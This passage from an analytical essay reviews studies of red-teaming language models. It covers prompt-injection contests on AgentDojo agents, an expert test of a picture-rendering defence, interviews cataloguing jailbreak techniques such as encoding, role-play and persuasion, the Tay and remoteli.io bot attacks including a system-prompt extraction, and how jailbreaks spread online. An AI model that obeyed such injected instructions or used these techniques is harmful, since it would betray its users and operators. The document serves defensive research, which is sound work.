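At least one player succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination and the search ran only once. The probability model for many attackers implies that repeated runs would help the search too. If each new run had an independent 5% chance of solving a combination that the first run had missed, at least one of 50 new runs would solve it 92% of the time.

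Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. All three also chose how much effort to put into each combination. On this evidence, the search was roughly as good as one strong player and worse than the crowd.

Both were far better than a fixed attack. On GPT-5 Mini with no defence, AgentDojo's standard attack text never worked, but the search succeeded 75% of the time. Some defences also made models worse at ordinary tasks. With the Protect AI filter, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of these tasks, down from 74%, and the search still succeeded 90% of the time.

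### Seven paid experts

A small group of experts makes it easier to record how much effort went into the attacks. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) hired seven experts to test a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it. Models learn to follow instructions mainly from text, so they may read an instruction in a picture without following it.

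The experts worked for 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000. They attacked four models on 42 AgentDojo banking tasks, each with a goal for the attacker, and could see the agent's answers and tool calls. They submitted 2,894 strategies, about 20 an hour. Of these, 386 (13%) worked on at least one model, as text or as a picture. The successful strategies therefore cost about $52 each, although many of them probably exploit the same weakness.

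Zhang and colleagues also used two automated methods. One trained a small model to write short endings for fixed attack templates, with 200 trials for each task and goal. The other had a language model write and revise whole templates. The researchers then tried every attack that any method had found on all the models, and counted a task as broken if at least one attack worked:

| Model | Human attacks, text | Human attacks, picture | All attacks, text | All attacks, picture |
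|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 7.1% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 21.4% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% | 14.3% | 11.9% |

On GPT-5.4 mini, the automated methods broke many tasks that the experts had failed to break. On GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, they broke none that the experts hadn't. But neither method had targeted those two models, so their attacks could work there only by transfer, while the experts had attacked both models directly. The results therefore don't establish that people are better at attacking strong models.

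Zhang and colleagues state that the combined figures cover 45 tasks, three more than the experts attempted, but the percentages seem to be out of 42. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of tasks out of 42, while 14.3%, which is 6 out of 42, does not match a whole number out of 45. If 42 is correct, the automated methods added 15 tasks to the experts' 20 on GPT-5.4 mini with text attacks, and four to the experts' nine with picture attacks.

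The defence made a large difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 but saved only one task for each of the two strongest models. In a separate test of software repairs, it lowered the success rates of two of three models by 9 or 10 percentage points, because the models had to read code from pictures and one misread character can ruin an edit. In the researchers' tests of longer tasks, it also raised the price of using the models by 26% to 55%.

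The seven experts and the 500 contest entrants attacked different models and defences, so their results don't show which kind of group is more efficient. Zhang and colleagues know how many hours their experts worked, so they can say how much labour the result took, but nobody recorded how long the contest entrants spent thinking about attacks they never sent.

### Invited attackers and an open demonstration

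In 2025, Anthropic tested its constitutional classifiers through a bug bounty for invited participants and a demonstration open to anyone. These classifiers are filters intended to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden questions instead of one.

Success in such a test can be partial, because a model may answer only half of a dangerous question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) includes instructions for a judge that compares each answer with a list of topics a full answer should cover. The answer must cover a set number of them, and the judge also considers whether it is accurate, technical and practical enough to use. An answer that covers five of ten topics can pass if the threshold is five but fails if it is six, so the choice of threshold can change how many successful attacks are counted in the same conversations.

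A comparison of invited and public attackers therefore needs the same questions, threshold and safeguard, but Anthropic's safeguard went through several versions. In the acknowledgements of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank the British and American government AI institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing "various versions" of their later system. To separate the effect of new filters from that of new attackers, Anthropic could replay the attacks from the bug bounty against the filters used in the demonstration, and the attacks from the demonstration against the filters used in the bug bounty.

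### Teams against individuals

None of these comparisons shows whether people find more when they work together. The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* comes closest. All players combined scored 100% and the best individual scored 75%, but the combined players also had far more attempts. LLMail-Inject ranked teams without giving individuals the same number of submissions.

A fair experiment would give teams and solo players the same number of attempts per person against a fresh-session target. An organiser could recruit 160 people and randomly assign 80 to teams of four, with 400 attempts per team. The other 80 would work alone, with 100 attempts each. After the contest, the organiser would sort the solo players into random groups of four and count a group as successful if any member had broken the target.

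This last step is necessary because four people have a better chance than one even if they never speak. If each solo player has a 20% chance of success, at least one of four succeeds 59% of the time (1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 0.59). Teams that succeeded 50% of the time would do much better than individuals but worse than four people working separately, perhaps because all four followed the same unsuccessful idea. If teams succeeded 75% of the time, the extra 16 percentage points would be evidence that sharing ideas had helped.

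## Interviews with attackers and records of uninvited crowds

Without such an experiment, the evidence on how attackers help each other comes mainly from interviews and their public posts. Much of it concerns people no organiser had invited.

### How researchers found the attackers

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, the first two months after ChatGPT's release. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included research scientists, a game designer, an artist, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems) and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Few were women. They approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed.

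The researchers stopped when further interviews no longer changed their categories. This would be stronger evidence that the categories were complete if the interviewees had worked separately. One interviewee estimated that the whole scene was at most a dozen active people on Twitter. People who read each other's posts will describe similar methods, so the researchers may have covered one group's methods and missed others.

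Inie and colleagues define red-teaming of language models as a manual, non-malicious search for a model's limits. They add that it depends on team effort and an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why they work. The team effort and lack of malice partly reflect how participants were recruited. Researchers who look for people sharing jailbreaks openly will find few who are malicious or work alone, so the study can't show how common cooperation is among attackers in general.

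### From interviews to 35 techniques

The study used grounded theory, a method in which researchers develop their categories from the data instead of testing a hypothesis. The interviews came to 1,603 minutes of video, or about 57 minutes per person. Two researchers labelled three interviews together, then invited one of those interviewees to join them as an analyst. The three labelled ten interviews separately and two together, and the first author labelled the remaining 13 alone. This produced 265 labels, attached to more than 2,000 passages.

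For the list of techniques, they took the 190 passages labelled "strategy" and the 134 labelled "tool", noted similarities and differences, and drafted a list of names. They then reread the passages to check that the descriptions matched what people had said. The result was 12 strategies in five groups:

| Group | Strategies | Example of a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding, prompt injection, stylising | Writing the request in a computer encoding |
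| Rhetoric | Persuasion, Socratic questioning | Starting with a small request and escalating |
| Possible worlds | Emulation, world-building | Asking the model to imitate an imaginary computer |
| Fictionalising | Switching genres, re-storying, role-play | Asking for the forbidden content as a poem |
| Stratagems | Scattershot, meta-prompting | Regenerating the answer until one gets through |

The list of 35 techniques contains only 34 different ones, because text that makes the model treat a message as finished appears under both encoding and prompt injection. The researchers wanted to map the range of methods, so they chose not to count how many people used each one. The list therefore doesn't show which techniques are common or how often they work.

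Interviews can reveal techniques that a contest would miss. Inie and colleagues suggest that HackAPrompt's fixed target phrase may have influenced its players' strategies. The people they interviewed chose their own goals. Some looked for bias, which would have earned nothing in HackAPrompt, by asking neutral-sounding questions about nationality or social class.

### Why people attack models without a prize

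Most of the interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity and for fun. One interviewee said he could spend an hour or two in a "trance state" of trial and error. Another asked a model to write a fight between two fictional characters and preferred the scene it wrote instead, in which they discussed their feelings.

Many also worried about what the technology might do. One interviewee wanted the public to see that a clever opponent could quickly defeat OpenAI's safeguards. Others had professional reasons, including hoping to be hired to do this work. Attention was another motive, and one person's tweet of a ChatGPT parody reached about 100,000 people.

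These motives probably influence which failures people look for, as prizes do. A shocking or funny answer makes a better screenshot than a slow leak of customer records. Yet several interviewees doubted that offensive language, which got most of the press coverage, was the most serious problem. They worried more about misinformation, automated hacking and systems that act on text from strangers. One pointed out that a rude answer hardly matters unless a bot sends it to people other than the attacker.

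Most interviewees who were not professionals estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, so their experience is weak evidence of what a patient thief could do in a month.

### How findings pass from one person to another

Interviewees shared findings on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and one mentioned TikTok. In group chats, someone would post a strange result and others would adopt or change the idea. One interviewee compared this to improvised theatre. Some people collected other people's discoveries. One person who did this in a blog post insisted that he had invented few of the examples and that the credit belonged to the people who had posted them.

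Professional testers also copied from the public. One team began with a formal academic method, then started again and built its tools the way Twitter users did. A company that both hires professionals and invites the public may therefore get less variety than it expects.

Most interviewees had no organised record of their prompts or the results, although many thought they should keep one. One criticised people who regenerate an answer 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and call the model "12% toxic". That figure at least accounts for the failed attempts, whereas a single posted screenshot doesn't show how many attempts it took. If 1,000 people try a prompt and only the 12 who succeed post the result, readers won't know that the other 988 failed.

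The interviews are good evidence that attackers borrow and modify each other's ideas. They don't measure how much this helps them, because nobody knows what the 28 interviewees would have found without each other's posts.

### Tay

An earlier crowd attack, on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, left a public record. Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 with the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes how users goaded it into offensive statements about race and politics. Tay sent more than 93,000 tweets before Microsoft shut it down after a day.

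Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, organised part of the attack. Know Your Meme, a website about internet culture, reports that one thread received 315 replies, with over 15 screenshots of conversations with Tay. Participants could see which messages had worked and try them immediately.

The most useful discovery was that Tay would repeat a user's words on request. Screenshots from the day suggest that somebody found this almost six hours after the first 4chan thread began, and that instructions appeared on the board about five minutes later. Anyone who read them could then make Tay repeat their words without any skill at persuasion.

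It is less clear whether Tay itself changed. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of accounts of AI failures, claims that Tay absorbed some of the attackers' language and later used it unprompted. If so, Tay was a shared-state target, and one person's abuse could appear in another's conversation. Smerity argues in *TayAndYou* that Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all. Many of the replies that drew attention were almost exact copies of older messages, which suggests that the offensive material was already in Tay's training data.

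Either explanation could account for Tay's offensive replies to innocent questions. Microsoft could have tested which was right by putting the same questions to the original version of Tay and to the version it shut down. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*) that users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which fits both explanations. The popular story that the internet taught a chatbot to be racist in a day therefore remains unproven, although the attackers clearly learned from each other.

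### The remoteli.io bot

According to *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), a recruitment company released a Twitter bot on 15 September 2022. The bot used OpenAI's GPT-3 to reply to tweets that mentioned remote work. Four days earlier, the data researcher Riley Goodside had publicly demonstrated that GPT-3 would abandon its instructions if a user told it to.

People soon tried this on the bot by mentioning remote work and adding their own instructions. One made it threaten to overthrow the president if he didn't support remote work. Another obtained its original instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work and to write as "we". According to The Decoder, the attacker interrupted the instructions, gave the bot a nonsensical task, interrupted again and asked for the original instructions. The nonsensical task let the attacker check that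 the first interruption had worked.

Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reports that hundreds of people tried the attack before the bot shut down. They needed no programming skills, and Twitter displayed the successful messages and the bot's replies.

The bot probably didn't change. Willison told Ars Technica that the weakness exists wherever software adds a user's text to a fixed set of instructions, and neither account mentions the bot having a memory. If it worked this way, it was a fresh-session target, and only the attackers learned from earlier attempts.

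Sharing also gave the company little time to respond. A private report of the first success might have let the company fix or withdraw the bot before hundreds of people abused it. But the public failure alerted other developers to the problem, which was one reason Inie and colleagues' interviewees gave for posting their findings.

### How jailbreaks spread and stop working

Most jailbreaks spread more slowly. *Do Anything Now* (2023) traces shared prompts across several online platforms and finds that they usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, more of them appeared on sites that offered jailbreak prompts and a language model together as a service, so users no longer had to follow the original discussions.

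Some groups tried to prevent this spread. Users who shared a family of prompts called "Anarchy" on Discord asked each other not to post them publicly, because they wanted to avoid detection. They did this even though they had no prize to protect. The prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, so a developer who watches only public websites could miss such prompts for months.

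According to *PrompTrend* (2025), 42.9% of jailbreaks first appeared on Discord. This figure depends on which platforms the researchers can observe, since someone may have shared a prompt in a private chat before posting it. Attacks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub.

Even these low rates can be useful to an attacker with many prompts. If each of 100 prompts had an independent 2.8% chance of working, at least one would work 94% of the time.

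Discord attacks also succeeded more often against Claude models (3.9%) than against OpenAI's (1.6%). *PrompTrend* suggests that chat platforms encourage psychological tactics, to which Claude models were more vulnerable. Alternatively, OpenAI may have already blocked more of these prompts, since many early jailbreaks targeted ChatGPT.

A prompt can stay popular after it stops working. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses votes from the website Jailbreak Chat to simulate which prompts people chose during 2023. Simulated novices choose a prompt with probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). Simulated experts choose based on how quickly a prompt's net votes are rising.

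Suppose an old prompt has 900 votes and gained 10 this week, while a new one has 100 and gained 90. The novices choose the old prompt 90% of the time, and the experts choose the new one 90% of the time. If a developer has blocked the old prompt, most of the novices' attempts will fail, but the prompt's vote total may take a long time to reflect this. The resulting curves show how interest may have moved between prompts, not what people sent to a model.

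The people Inie and colleagues interviewed saw attacks stop working from week to week, as developers read the same public posts they did. In *LLM red teamers* (Dolan, 2025), Inie says that the exact wording of an attack is unlikely to transfer between models, while the underlying strategies last longer. Players in later contests did reuse general approaches, which fits her claim, but in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest some near-identical templates also worked on several models.

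It is also hard to predict when a class of attack will disappear. One interviewee wondered whether prompt injection had lasted only from early to late 2022, because the classic version no longer seemed to work on Anthropic's model. More than two years later, players in Gray Swan's contests were still succeeding with indirect prompt injection.

### What happens when attacks become datasets

Researchers often turn shared attacks into datasets, which developers use to test later models. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design, build or reuse such datasets. Some wrote new prompts, some adapted existing collections and others drew on people's conversations with models. Their aims ranged from observing jailbreaks in everyday use to filling technical or regulatory gaps.

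The practitioners treated red-teaming as either exploration or classification, depending on their discipline. An explorer might follow an odd answer to see where it leads. Someone building a classifier needs examples that fit defined categories of harm, so they could be unable to use a conversation that an explorer considers a discovery.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that practitioners' ideas of risk often leave out the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. The agent Jarvis, which disclosed bank details when a stranger asked for its owner's emails, shows why these details matter. The request would look harmless in a dataset that stored nothing else, because the harm depended on who was asking, what was in the mailbox and what the agent had said earlier.

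Many datasets contain mostly English prompts and come from institutions in richer countries. A varied crowd may notice a failure in another language or over a long conversation, but later tests will miss it if the dataset records only single English prompts. The interviews help explain how such gaps arise, but they can't show how many real failures the datasets miss.

### Testing for a stereotype one has faced

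People who have experienced a form of prejudice may recognise it in answers that seem reasonable to others. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans call these universities *jibangdae* and assume that people from them are less able than graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul.

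This stereotype is easy to miss because it looks like a judgement of merit. A model might advise an employer to prefer a candidate from a famous university and present this as common sense. Someone who has lost a job to such reasoning is more likely to notice that the advice is based on the university instead of the person. Kim and colleagues found that participants used their experiences of discrimination to work out how to elicit bias. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did.

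All 20 participants belonged to the affected group, so the study doesn't show how many of these biases outsiders would have missed. An organiser could measure this by giving group members and outsiders the same model and the same amount of time, then asking judges to assess the biases each group reported without knowing the testers' backgrounds.

Participants had to make a model insult a group they belonged to, then read the output closely enough to assess it. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their group's identity. They also felt a greater sense of agency, because they saw themselves as protecting other people from biased systems.

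Before the sessions, Kim and colleagues warned applicants about offensive content and screened them for symptoms of trauma. Of the 117 people who had expressed interest, they excluded seven whose answers included signs such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and gave those seven information about counselling. An open contest usually can't screen people like this, so its participants may suffer more than the 20 in these sessions did.

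Participants earned $38 for each session of 120 to 150 minutes, or about $15 to $19 an hour. They completed questionnaires on mood, self-esteem and awareness of stigma before and after the session. Comparing the questionnaires can show short-term changes, but because no group spent the time on a neutral task, it can't separate the effect of the biased answers from the effect of a long, tiring session. It also can't show whether the stress or the sense of agency would last if someone did this work every week.
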